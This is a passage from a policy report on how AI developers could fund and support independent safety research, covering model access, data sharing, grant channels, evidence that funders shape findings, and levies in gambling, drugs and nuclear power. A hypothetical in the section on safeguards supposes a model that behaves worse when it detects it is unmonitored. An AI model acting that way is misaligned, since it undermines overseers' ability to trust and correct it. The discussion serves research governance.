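*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access as often limited to black-box use and dependent on the developer's discretion. It adds a category of "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data and the developer's own test results.

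#### What access costs the developer

Model access uses little compute compared with training, but staff have to set it up and supervise it. The risk of a leak is a bigger drawback. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can work out parts of a model's design from its answer probabilities, and with white-box access might recover some of its weights. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the model on its own servers, recording everything outsiders do and closing their accounts on an agreed date.

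Model access would be hard to price. A developer still has its model after giving researchers access, so the billions it spent on training would overstate its contribution. If the model is worth $10 billion to the company and access adds a one-in-10,000 chance of losing that value, the expected loss is $1 million. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $100 million, and nobody can measure which is closer to the truth. A rule should therefore require access in addition to any payment, rather than let developers deduct what they say access is worth from what they pay.

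Access can also be too short. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. In a week, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses but usually can't design new tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators work permanently inside their companies, which could remove that deadline. Other researchers need the same version of a model to stay available long after its release, or nobody can repeat their experiments.

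#### Account bans and the safe harbour

Even customers with an ordinary account can lose it for doing safety research. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues write that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. A developer could suspend the account of anyone who ran them, often with no formal appeal process. That threat alone could lead a researcher who used the same account for other projects to drop the work.

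Researchers in the United States also risk a lawsuit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, or the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that prohibits breaking digital locks. Companies have used the anti-hacking law against security researchers.

Longpre and colleagues ask developers to offer a *legal safe harbour*, a promise not to sue researchers for good-faith research, and a *technical safe harbour*, a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. In return, researchers would have to obey the law, protect users' privacy and report faults responsibly. OpenAI extended its existing protections to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the paper.

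One objection to a safe harbour is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Longpre and colleagues would have independent third parties help review applications in advance, or at least review disputed suspensions, and would protect nobody who broke the disclosure rules. That seems reasonable. A developer might occasionally protect the wrong person, but it can already block legitimate accounts by mistake, and a safe harbour requires hardly any money or compute. The protection is limited, because a company's promise doesn't bind a public prosecutor or let a researcher see anything that an ordinary customer can't.

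### Data

Developers hold several kinds of records that would help safety researchers. Usage logs contain what people asked a model and what it answered, so they can show how often users seek help with self-harm or fraud. Incident records describe failures and misuse that the company noticed. Training data can help explain where a model learned something dangerous. Copying these records is easy, but developers' staff need time to find the right ones and remove personal details.

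Privacy is the main objection to sharing usage logs, and a serious one, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. Deleting names isn't enough if the conversation itself identifies someone. A developer could instead run automated classifiers on the logs for researchers, as in the loneliness project by MIT and OpenAI, and return only totals. Researchers would then have to trust that the developer ran the classifiers on the right records.

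Developers also treat training data as a trade secret. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, explains that a dataset can give a company an advantage if rivals don't have it or even know about it. He adds that critics allege companies also keep data secret because disclosure might provide evidence for copyright lawsuits. Belfield considers which information companies could publish and which they should show only to trusted bodies such as their home governments. For example, a company might tell the public whether its data includes biological sequences but keep the details confidential. Charnock and colleagues go further at their highest level of disclosure, which would let approved evaluators search the dataset under controlled conditions.

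Records that a company selects can also mislead. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) reports findings that social media companies' research tools left out about half of what users saw on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's main feed. Even complete logs record what a system did but not how it affected people, so researchers studying loneliness still need money for surveys.

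### Europe's law on data for researchers

The European Union already compels some companies to share data with researchers. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers, including those at non-profits, can ask for data that is publicly visible on a service (European Commission, 2025), and the company decides on these requests. Vetted researchers, who meet stricter conditions, can also apply for data that the company keeps private, and a national regulator decides on these applications.

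Applicants for private data must study a "systemic risk" to the EU, such as harm to elections or to children, have no commercial interests and keep the data secure. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026), reporting a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, adds that they must apply separately for each platform. By his account, only academic institutions qualify, but AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that has applied for Google's data on AI-written search summaries, says non-commercial research organisations do too. The difference matters for AI safety groups that are not universities, such as Palisade.

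#### Results so far

The route to private data opened in October 2025, and researchers have gained little from it. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that no researcher had obtained any data. According to Bruns, regulators still hadn't approved any applications in mid-September. Vermeulen and Lemoine write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access, but they have probably mistaken its application for an approval.

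DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened. Two of the team's members had already taken part in a pilot of the procedure. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the application. It found fault with five of seven points, including the team's evidence that it was independent of commercial interests and could keep the data secure. Some delay is natural in a new system, but a wait this long would take up about a third of a one-year research grant.

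The rules on public data show that compulsion can work, though slowly. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the social network X accepted only 4.7 percent of requests. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, of which Stravato Emes attributes €40 million to its failures on researcher access. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) notes that X offered researchers no more than anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International free access to public data before the Hungarian elections. The court also confirmed that researchers can sue in the country where they are based.

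#### What the law could do for AI safety

The Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules on 31 August 2026 by classing it as a very large search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They argue that ordinary chats could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission hasn't settled this. Whether a university could repeat the loneliness study without OpenAI's permission might depend on the answer.

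The law also covers companies based on how many users they have rather than how dangerous their models are, so it would miss a developer with a very capable model and few customers. The law also doesn't define "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this by offering only anonymised, ready-made datasets. A researcher who asked for a recording of a model's internal activity would first have to argue that it counted as data.

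Researchers also have difficulty requesting records they don't know exist. Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* reports that companies must publish catalogues of their internal data, but Bruns calls the catalogues published so far highly superficial. A similar law for AI developers could avoid some of these problems by naming the records it covers, such as incident reports, and setting deadlines for handing them over.

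### Which forms can replace one another

Researchers can use cash to buy inference credits and, as long as chips are available, to rent them. Credits and chips replace cash less well, because a researcher can't pay an assistant with them. Access to a model or to records can't replace cash either. For example, researchers who obtain data under the European law still have to find money to process it.

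Researchers can use open-weight models instead of closed ones to study how language models work in general, but not to establish whether a particular closed product is safe. They can similarly use chat histories donated by volunteers instead of usage logs, and a grant can pay to recruit the volunteers. But volunteers may differ from other users, and Stravato Emes notes that the files companies give to individual users are often incomplete.

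A rule that fixed only a sum of money would leave out model access and data, which only developers have. Requiring a percentage of access makes no sense, because a qualified researcher either can or can't examine a model's internals. A list of entitlements works better for both access and data. The list should be specific, because people can disagree about what counts as the "appropriate" access that the EU's code of practice asks for. It could include full reasoning text, model versions without safeguards, retraining without a filter, incident records, and white-box study on the developer's own servers.

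Each entitlement would also need to last a minimum time, protect researchers from account bans and give them the right to publish after a security check. The developer should have to host a minimum number of projects a year. Otherwise, it could recognise every entitlement but keep researchers waiting for access. Someone other than the developer would decide who qualified.

For anything researchers can buy, money is usually better than a fixed quantity of compute because it is more flexible. A fixed quantity protects them when chips become scarce or expensive, but the rule could offer the same protection by letting the fund that receives the money take part of it as chip time at the previous year's average price. If that price was $2.50 an hour and chips now cost $5, the fund would get 400,000 chip-hours for $1 million, instead of the 200,000 it could rent. The developer would bear the risk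 of rising prices, but its long-term contracts help it manage that risk.

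## Who should hand out the resources

Whoever hands out a developer's money or chips can decide which questions researchers study and whether they can finish their work. A developer could hand out these resources itself, or leave that to a fund it shares with rivals, a charity or group of universities, or a public body. The table shows how a typical grant moves through each channel.

| Channel | Who picks the topics | Who sees results first | Who can stop the money | How quickly help arrives |
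|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own grants | The developer | Often the developer | The developer | Days for credits, about three months for a grant |
| Pooled industry fund | The fund's managers and advisers | Usually the fund's managers | The managers, or members that stop paying in | Up to a year |
| Charity or university consortium | The charity's staff or the member universities | The researchers, unless they owe the funder reports | The charity or its donors | Quickly for credits, usually months for large grants |
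| Public body | Officials | Officials, through regular reports | Officials and ministers | Three to four months, if the body keeps to its timetable |

### The developer's own grants

A developer that runs its own scheme can hand out resources quickly. When OpenAI opened applications for its $10 million alignment grants in December 2023, it set a deadline of 18 February and promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. Credits can arrive even sooner, because nobody has to buy or install anything.

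When a developer hands out the resources itself, it writes the call for proposals, chooses the winners and drafts the contract. Companies that sponsor university research often ask to read papers a month or two before publication, to protect secrets and file patents. A developer may therefore learn about an awkward result before anyone else does, and it can decline to renew the grant without giving a reason.

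### The Frontier Model Forum's fund

Four developers and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023. Originally, an outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund as an intermediary between the donors and the researchers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the first grants in 2024 went to researchers the fund had approached, for new ways of testing models. The fund promised to make the results public.

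It would pay only for research on models that developers had already deployed. The reason was practical, since outsiders can ordinarily get access only to deployed models. But the restriction meant that no project could find a fault in a model before its release, when a finding is most likely to cause a delay.

The next round was slow. The fund asked for proposals in late 2024 and closed the call in January 2025, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published on 11 December 2025, named eleven groups, chosen from more than 100 proposals, that shared over $5 million. They waited at most eleven months after the call closed, since they may have received the money before the announcement.

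By then the fund had lost its outside manager, the Meridian Institute, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund itself since then. The Forum's member companies finance it through fees, and their representatives make up its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. At least four of the six board members listed in the Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) had jobs in policy, public affairs or global affairs at the companies.

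The donors probably didn't intend to make the fund less independent. The organization that managed it closed, and their own association, the Forum, was the obvious replacement. They could have avoided the loss of independence by naming another outside body in advance. The Forum now plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks, which suggests that the fund is winding down.

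A pool does have one advantage over a single donor. If a finding embarrasses OpenAI, Google has no reason to stop paying for the research and might even welcome the result. This protection disappears when a finding threatens every member, for instance by showing that a safety method they all use doesn't work.

### Charities and universities

Charities can pay for research that no developer would choose to fund, and some have a lot of money. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder, expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months on its 2025 call for technical AI safety research, more than the total of all gifts to outside safety research that developers have announced since 2023. Applicants could request anything from a quick supply of credits to the cost of starting a new organisation. Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) gives priority to proposals in four areas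 that the institute chose, and allows it to pay for longer projects in instalments as researchers reach milestones.

A charity's donors may have their own interests. Jaan Tallinn, one of the philanthropists behind the AI Safety Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Charitable funding can also end suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, which supported AI safety research, collapsed in November 2022 with the cryptocurrency exchange whose founders paid for it, and some researchers never received the grants it had promised them.

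Universities can form a consortium and run their own chips, as the members of Empire AI in New York do. No AI company can then switch off the machines halfway through an experiment. But a consortium will serve its own members first, so a small non-profit like Palisade might have to find a university partner to use the chips.

### Public bodies

The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is the best example of a public body handing out developers' money. AISI set the research priorities and opened the call on 30 July 2025. Its *How to apply* gave 5 to 19 November as the planned dates for decisions, 14 to 16 weeks after the call opened. AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

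Each shortlisted team worked with an AISI researcher, called a research sponsor, to improve its proposal. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that sponsors could not sit on the final assessment panel, because they might favour the teams they had helped. A separate selection board made the decisions.

The companies' role is less clear. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria, and the funders include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company could in principle pass over a project that would test its own model. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's grant did not influence the selection process and only paid for more projects that reviewers had already vetted. Donating after the vetting is a good way for a company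 to avoid influencing the choice of topics. The separation would be even clearer if the Alignment Project's advisory board didn't include Zico Kolter, who also sits on OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

#### What officials can do after the award

AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), keeps considerable control over the grants it pays for directly. Under DSIT's standard contract, officials review each grant monthly and either side can end it at any time with 30 working days' notice. DSIT can also suspend payments or demand money back if, in its opinion, a team has made too little progress, or if an employee has brought the department into disrepute. An embarrassing paper probably shouldn't count as disrepute, but a team that depends on the grant might avoid publishing one in case it does.

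DSIT reimburses teams after they have paid their own bills. A team that rented chips on 1 March would have until mid-April to claim the cost, and DSIT would pay within 30 days of approving the claim, so the money might arrive in mid-May. This is an improvement, because UK AISI used to make successful applicants wait until the end of the project. The Alignment Project also offers credits for Amazon's and other companies' computers, so a small non-profit doesn't have to find the cash first.

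Researchers keep the rights to what they produce. DSIT gets a permanent licence to use and publish the material in support of other projects, which would make it harder for a university to suppress a result. AISI told applicants that whether funders can restrict publication would depend on the funder and the project. This is a serious gap in a programme whose backers include several AI companies, and applicants shouldn't have to ask whether they will be free to publish.

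When AISI announced the 60 grants, it said another round would open in summer 2026. But according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

#### The American pilot

In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, models and data. Federal agencies supplied some of these resources and companies donated the rest. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, testing and the effects of AI on society. Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change.

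The pilot's reviewers choose among applications, but a donor that restricts its gift to one subject has already made the most important choice, which is what to study. A contribution rule could prevent this by requiring developers to give without naming a subject. In 2025 the NSF invited proposals to run an operations centre that would take the resource beyond the pilot stage.

### The case for letting developers choose

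Developers' researchers see new models first, so they often know best which questions matter. They can tell an outside team that a problem it wants to study has already gone away, or that a strange new one has appeared. A panel of professors might spend a year funding research on models that are already out of date.

OpenAI argues for a division of labour. It says developers are uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while independent teams are valuable for theory and for ideas that don't fit any company's plans. This is partly right. The three projects AISI chose to describe concern an AI system designed to be safe from the start, the economics of rules and incentives, and more predictable ways of training models. A company might well neglect all three. But if outsiders did only this sort of work, nobody independent would be checking the models people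 use.

AISI's planned timetable was only slightly longer than OpenAI's, and the developers' own pooled fund took far longer than either, so there is little support here for the complaint that public funds are slow. In UK AISI's *Grants*, the timetable for its smaller Challenge Fund implies a decision in about eight to ten weeks. AISI may miss these targets, and the cancelled summer round is a worse delay for anyone who was planning to apply.

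The worry about politics is more serious. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In spring 2025 the NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants, including some for research on misinformation, because they no longer matched the agency's priorities. A government that wants an AI company to build data centres in its country may also dislike a paper that criticises the company.

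Neither problem requires giving developers the final say. Even without a vote, they can suggest topics, explain what they have seen and warn a panel about projects that won't work. Governments' influence is harder to limit. The best protection is probably to split the money between a public body and at least one independent charity, so that a researcher turned down by one for bad reasons can apply to the other.

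### Evidence that funders shape findings

The most thorough evidence comes from medicine. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined the results of 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies funded by manufacturers with those funded by others. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a conclusion in its favour. If half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 percent of the manufacturers' studies would.

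This doesn't prove that manufacturers distort research, because they may mostly test products they already expect to succeed. But the conclusions of their studies also matched the results less often, and better products wouldn't explain that. The manufacturers' studies were at least as good as the others by the usual measures of quality, such as whether patients and doctors knew who was getting the drug. Someone who checked only the methods would therefore tend to miss the problem.

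These findings apply most directly when a developer pays for tests of its own model, because those tests evaluate a product. They are much less relevant to a mathematician working on a theory of alignment.

Tobacco companies had something closer to a pooled AI fund. From 1954, American cigarette makers jointly paid for university research through a body later called the Council for Tobacco Research. Outside scientists on an advisory board approved its grants, and much of the work was sound. But a lot of it examined the basic biology of disease rather than the more urgent question of whether cigarettes caused cancer. The industry's lawyers also helped choose "special projects" that bypassed the board. The council closed in 1998 as part of the industry's legal settlements.

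The same year, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published a study of 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Industry ties predicted a review's conclusion far better than the quality of the review did.

Cigarette makers denied for decades that their product was dangerous, whereas the heads of several AI companies warn the public about theirs, so it would be unfair to expect anything like 29 out of 31. The council's history is more useful as a warning about which topics get funded. An AI fund could pay for excellent studies of how criminals misuse chatbots and never fund research on whether its members' models obey instructions.

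Research on company funding in AI is weaker. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked at computer science professors at four leading universities. Just over half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies, but this doesn't show whether the money affected anyone's findings. A comparison like the Cochrane review would be difficult for AI safety, because drug trials mostly test whether a treatment works, while safety papers address many different questions and often have no clear result for or against a product.

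### Testing the safeguards

Suppose a developer gives a university a one-year grant of $600,000, paid monthly. Five months in, and four weeks before the developer plans to release a new model, the researchers discover that the model behaves worse when there are signs that nobody is monitoring it. Fixing this would delay the release by a month and cost the developer $100 million, so the developer has far more to gain from keeping the finding quiet than the researchers have at stake in the grant.

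*Disclosure* means researchers name their funder when they publish. This helps readers judge a paper, but only if the paper is published. It would be more useful to register the project publicly at the start, with its question and expected completion date, as researchers do with drug trials. Journalists could then ask what happened to a missing result.

An independent panel may select projects that the developer would not have chosen to fund. To protect the researchers once they have started, the panel would also need to decide whether to end a grant.

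Denying the developer a veto on publication may not be enough protection. If the developer has 60 days to review a paper and releases the model 30 days into the review, the paper will come out a month after the model. For that release, the review has the same effect as a veto. A contract could limit the review to ten working days, let the developer remove only security-sensitive details, and send disputes to an outside arbiter. It should also let the researchers warn a regulator immediately.

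*Multi-year commitments* matter because a funder can punish researchers without interfering with their paper. If this grant had DSIT's notice period, the developer could end it about six weeks after the discovery. The university would have received roughly $320,000 and might have to dismiss people it had hired for the year. The developer couldn't do this if it had paid the full amount to a trustee at the start. A three-year grant would be better than a one-year grant because the team could publish, answer criticism and do a follow-up study before it needed to ask for more money. But long grants also protect bad work, which is another reason to let the panel stop one for fraud or lack of progress.

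Even with all four safeguards, researchers who need another grant from the same developer have a reason to describe the finding gently. A fund with several donors weakens that reason, and a compulsory contribution weakens it further because an offended developer still has to pay. Some influence will remain because a young researcher may see the developer as a future employer. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70 percent of people with new AI doctorates take jobs in industry.

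Judging by this case, developers should supply the money and chips but not hand them out. A public body or an independent charity would distribute them better if it received them in advance, used an outside panel and guaranteed the right to publish. The AI Safety Fund initially had an outside manager but lost it. The Alignment Project has a good selection process, but its notice period is too short and its publication rules are too vague.

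The developer in the example could still respond by refusing the researchers access to its next model, unless the fund's managers also decided who gets access.

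## Levies in other industries and the law on AI

Governments already make some industries pay for research, treatment or supervision connected with their products. Britain charges gambling companies, Italy charges drug makers and the European Union charges large online platforms. The United States charged nuclear power companies for about thirty years.

| Charge | Base | Rate | Threshold | Recipient | Result |
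|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British gambling levy, since 2025 | What operators keep after paying winnings | 0.1 to 1.1%, by type of gambling | A bill of £10 | Public bodies for research, prevention and treatment | Just under £120 million in the first year |
| Italian charge on drug promotion, since 2004 | Promotional spending, minus staff costs | 7% (originally 5%) | None | The national medicines agency | 282 independent studies from 2005 to 2018 |
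| EU supervisory fee, since 2023 | Users in the EU | Enough to cover costs, up to 0.05% of worldwide net income | 45 million monthly users | European Commission | Covered €42.56 million of costs in 2025, but a court annulled three of the first bills |
| US Nuclear Waste Fund, 1983 to 2014 | Nuclear electricity sold | 0.1 cent per kilowatt-hour | None | A federal fund for a disposal site | No site, and about $34 billion unspent |

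### Britain's gambling levy

Before 2025, the Gambling Commission, which regulates Britain's gambling industry, required companies to donate every year to organisations working on gambling harm as a condition of holding a licence. It had no legal power to set an amount, so companies could choose how much to give. According to the UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), contributions varied widely and many companies didn't pay their fair share. People also believed that the industry influenced where the money went, which eroded trust in the services the money paid for.

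More money alone wouldn't have solved the problem of trust. LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the industry, says that funding for the charity GamCare rose from a few million pounds in 2013 to tens of millions by 2025. The writer complains that charities funded this way blamed gamblers' behaviour rather than addictive products.

Gambling companies now pay a percentage of the previous year's *gross gambling yield*, the amount they keep after paying winnings. Online operators pay 1.1 percent, casinos and betting shops 0.5 percent and bingo halls 0.2 percent. The UK government says the rates reflect operating costs and levels of harmful gambling. The levy therefore charges companies roughly by risk, without anybody having to assess each one. A government could do the same for AI by charging a higher rate on, say, models that can carry out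 cyberattacks.

Ministers set the gambling levy's rates to raise a target amount. The regulator calculated that the rates first proposed would bring in about £84 million a year, so ministers increased them slightly to reach £90 million to £100 million. The levy then raised just under £120 million, according to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*. That was nearly a fifth more than the top of that range, even though officials had seen the industry's accounts for years. Their estimates could easily be much further out for an industry that grows as fast as AI.

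Research gets 20 percent of the gambling levy, prevention 30 percent and treatment 50 percent. Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation, a public body that funds much of British science, and the industry has no say in how it is spent. Innovate UK's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* puts the research budget for 2025–26 at £22.1 million. The budget has so far paid for a research centre led by four universities, 19 partnerships, 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence and four policy fellows. A minister told Parliament that a company that refuses to pay the levy risks losing its licence (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 12th February 2025*, 2025).

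It is too early to judge the research, but people have already argued about who gets the prevention money. LabourList complained in April 2026 that officials had turned away newer, independent charities on unspecified grounds while approving older ones with healthy reserves from years of industry funding. Officials later added seven groups in November, for a total of 40 (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*). An AI fund that asked applicants for a long financial record could similarly favour groups that developers had already supported.

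The levy exempts the National Lottery, partly because the lottery already contributes a lot to research, prevention and treatment. A similar exemption for AI developers would have the same drawback as giving them full credit for in-house safety spending.

Anthropic would have owed about $179 million on its revenue in the first half of 2026 under the terms that apply to online gambling. A fifth of that is $36 million, more than all the gifts to outside safety research that developers have announced since 2023.

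### Italy's charge on drug promotion

Italy's charge dates from *Legge 24 novembre 2003, n. 326* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2003). By 30 April each year, drug companies declare what they spent on promotion in the previous year, subtract the cost of promotional staff, and pay 5 percent of the rest. A 2021 law added 2 percentage points for research on rare diseases, according to DLA Piper's *Medicine promotion in Italy*.

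Drug companies promote the strengths of their own products to doctors, and the charge on this promotion helps pay for information that the companies have little reason to provide. The closest equivalent in AI would be a charge on capability research, used to pay for safety research.

Under the 2003 law, half of the 5 percent pays for drugs for rare diseases and for promising treatments not yet on sale. The other half pays for an independent information centre, monitoring of side effects, and research, including trials that compare one drug with another. The law doesn't guarantee research a minimum share of that half.

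#### What the research produced

*Italian program for independent research on drugs* (Traversa, Masiero and colleagues, 2016) followed 62 projects on rare diseases that the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA) funded between 2005 and 2007. By November 2015, results from 39 of them (63 percent) had appeared in a scientific journal, compared with 59 percent in a survey of trials approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada. Four of the published studies reported potential breakthroughs. Another twelve reached firm conclusions, six in favour of a treatment and six against. These categories rely on each study's own conclusions.

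One trial in 251 people with severe haemophilia compared a clotting protein made from human plasma with a genetically engineered version. Some patients develop antibodies that stop the protein from working, and this happened at an 87 percent higher rate with the engineered version, which is also far more expensive. Its manufacturers would have had little reason to pay for that comparison.

The research took a median of 74 months from signing a contract to publication. AI experiments usually take much less time than drug trials, but a fund with a similar delay would publish results about models that few people still used.

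Guaranteed income didn't keep the research steady either. The agency did not finish dealing with its 2012 call for proposals until March 2016, and by then the whole programme was on hold. Traversa and colleagues suggest that one reason was scepticism about the role and quality of independent research. The agency later started again. De Paola, Galliccia and colleagues (2026), in *Rare disease clinical trials in Italy (2022–May 2026)*, count 282 studies from nine calls between 2005 and 2018, and describe a new call for €17.8 million in 2025.

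#### A base that companies calculate themselves

The deduction for staff costs makes the Italian base harder to check. Under AIFA's *Autocertificazione e relativo contributo ex art. 48, commi 17 e 18* (2026), companies themselves report what share of their time employees spend on promotion. In the agency's example, one employee spends 30 percent, two spend 50 percent and three spend 100 percent, for an average of 71.67 percent. If a company with €6 million of chargeable promotion reclassified €1 million of it as staff costs, its bill would fall from €420,000 to €350,000.

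A regulator that charged AI developers by research compute would face the same difficulty with chips used for several purposes. Italy addresses it inexpensively by making false declarations a crime and requiring a declaration even from companies that spent nothing on promotion, so the agency can see which companies have failed to file.

### The EU's supervisory fee

The EU fee pays officials to enforce the Digital Services Act and does not fund research. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the cost of enforcement in 2025 at €46.14 million. Fees covered €42.56 million of that, and the EU budget covered the rest. About half of the fee money paid for the equivalent of 138 full-time staff. The report lists only about €10,000 for preparing researchers' access to data, though it counts IT support for the application portal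 under another heading.

The Commission divides the cost among platforms according to their number of users in the EU. It counted those users using estimates from two outside companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb (*TikTok Technology v Commission*, General Court of the European Union, 2025). It set out its method in an annex to each company's bill.

In September 2025 the court annulled the 2023 bills for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a *delegated act*, a type of EU legislation that the European Parliament or national governments can block. The court found nothing wrong with the companies' duty to pay. It left the bills in force for up to 12 months after its judgments became final so that the Commission could adopt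 the method properly.

Those judgments are not final, because the Commission has appealed them, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026). MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reported that Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and the pornography site Stripchat had brought new cases, in which they also object to calculating profits for a whole corporate group. In August, Brandstätter wrote in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (2026) that some smaller companies are also unsure whether they have enough users to come under the Commission's supervision.

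Some of the world's richest companies will litigate over their shares of about €43 million, so AI developers would surely litigate over $1 billion. A law that charged them by compute should specify how to count chips, how to adjust for their speed and which affiliates to include, because leaving those details to a regulator's letter would give developers an easy argument in court.

The cap on the fee has caused another dispute because it is a percentage of profit, so a platform with no profit pays nothing however many users it has. Meta and TikTok complained that this shifted the cost onto profitable companies, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. ChatGPT came under the Digital Services Act in August 2026, but the cap means OpenAI would owe no fee based on a year in which it made a loss.

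### The US Nuclear Waste Fund

American power companies paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity they sold, as the law firm Van Ness Feldman explains. In return, the federal government was supposed to open a permanent disposal site for their waste by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for the site.

By the end of the 2009 fiscal year, the Nuclear Waste Fund had received $17.1 billion in fees and $13.8 billion in interest. It had spent $7.3 billion and held $23.6 billion, according to Power Magazine. The Obama administration cut off money for Yucca Mountain that year, but nuclear power companies had to keep paying about $750 million a year, according to World Nuclear News' *Court orders halt to nuclear waste fees*. By 2011 the fund was earning more in interest than in fees, and *NWF Budget and Financial Management* describes its surplus as growing by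 about $2 billion a year.

The law required the Department of Energy to check every year that the nuclear waste fee matched the expected cost of disposal. The department never proposed a change. State utility regulators and the industry sued, and in November 2013 an appeals court found the department "apparently unable" to make a legally adequate assessment. Power Magazine's *Federal Court Suspends Nuclear Waste Fee Payments* reports that the court told the department to ask Congress to set the fee at zero. The department stopped charging the fee in May 2014, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI Welcomes Suspension of 750 Million Nuclear Waste Fee* (2014). By the institute's count, the fund then held about $34 billion.

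The law reserved the money for nuclear waste, but Congress still had to approve the spending each year. Congress also had a reason not to spend it, because unspent fees made the federal deficit look smaller. Money from a levy on AI developers could also go unspent if legislators lost interest in safety research or came to dislike its results.

To prevent this, the law could send the money straight to the fund's managers without an annual vote, and suspend the charge whenever the fund held more than two years' worth of grants. Suppose the fund received $1 billion a year and researchers could use $450 million a year. It would reach the two-year limit of $900 million after about 20 months, and developers would stop paying until the balance fell back to the limit.

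A fixed charge per unit would also work less well for AI than a percentage of spending. A tenth of a cent was a workable charge on electricity for decades, but the price of computing falls quickly, so a fixed charge would become a larger share of the cost. If 10²⁵ training operations cost $17 million, a charge of $170,000 on them is 1 percent of the cost. Once the same operations cost $8.5 million, the charge is 2 percent.

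### What carries over to AI

British ministers set the gambling levy at a sum that seemed useful and affordable, and promised to review the system by 2030. Some respondents to the government's consultation asked for more evidence on how much funding was needed. Governments can measure much of the harm from gambling, and Innovate UK cites a conservative estimate of £1.4 billion a year for Britain, but ministers didn't use that figure to set the levy, which raises about 9 percent of it. There is no comparable figure for catastrophic risk from AI, but a government could set an AI levy the same way, without first agreeing on the probability of disaster.

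A more important difference is that the AI industry is less settled. Britain and Italy collect from many companies, so their funds can survive if one goes bankrupt. In the earlier example of three AI developers, A would pay 94 percent of a charge based on revenue. If A failed or moved abroad, the fund would lose almost all its income. An AI fund would therefore need larger reserves than a gambling fund, perhaps enough to finish every project it had started.

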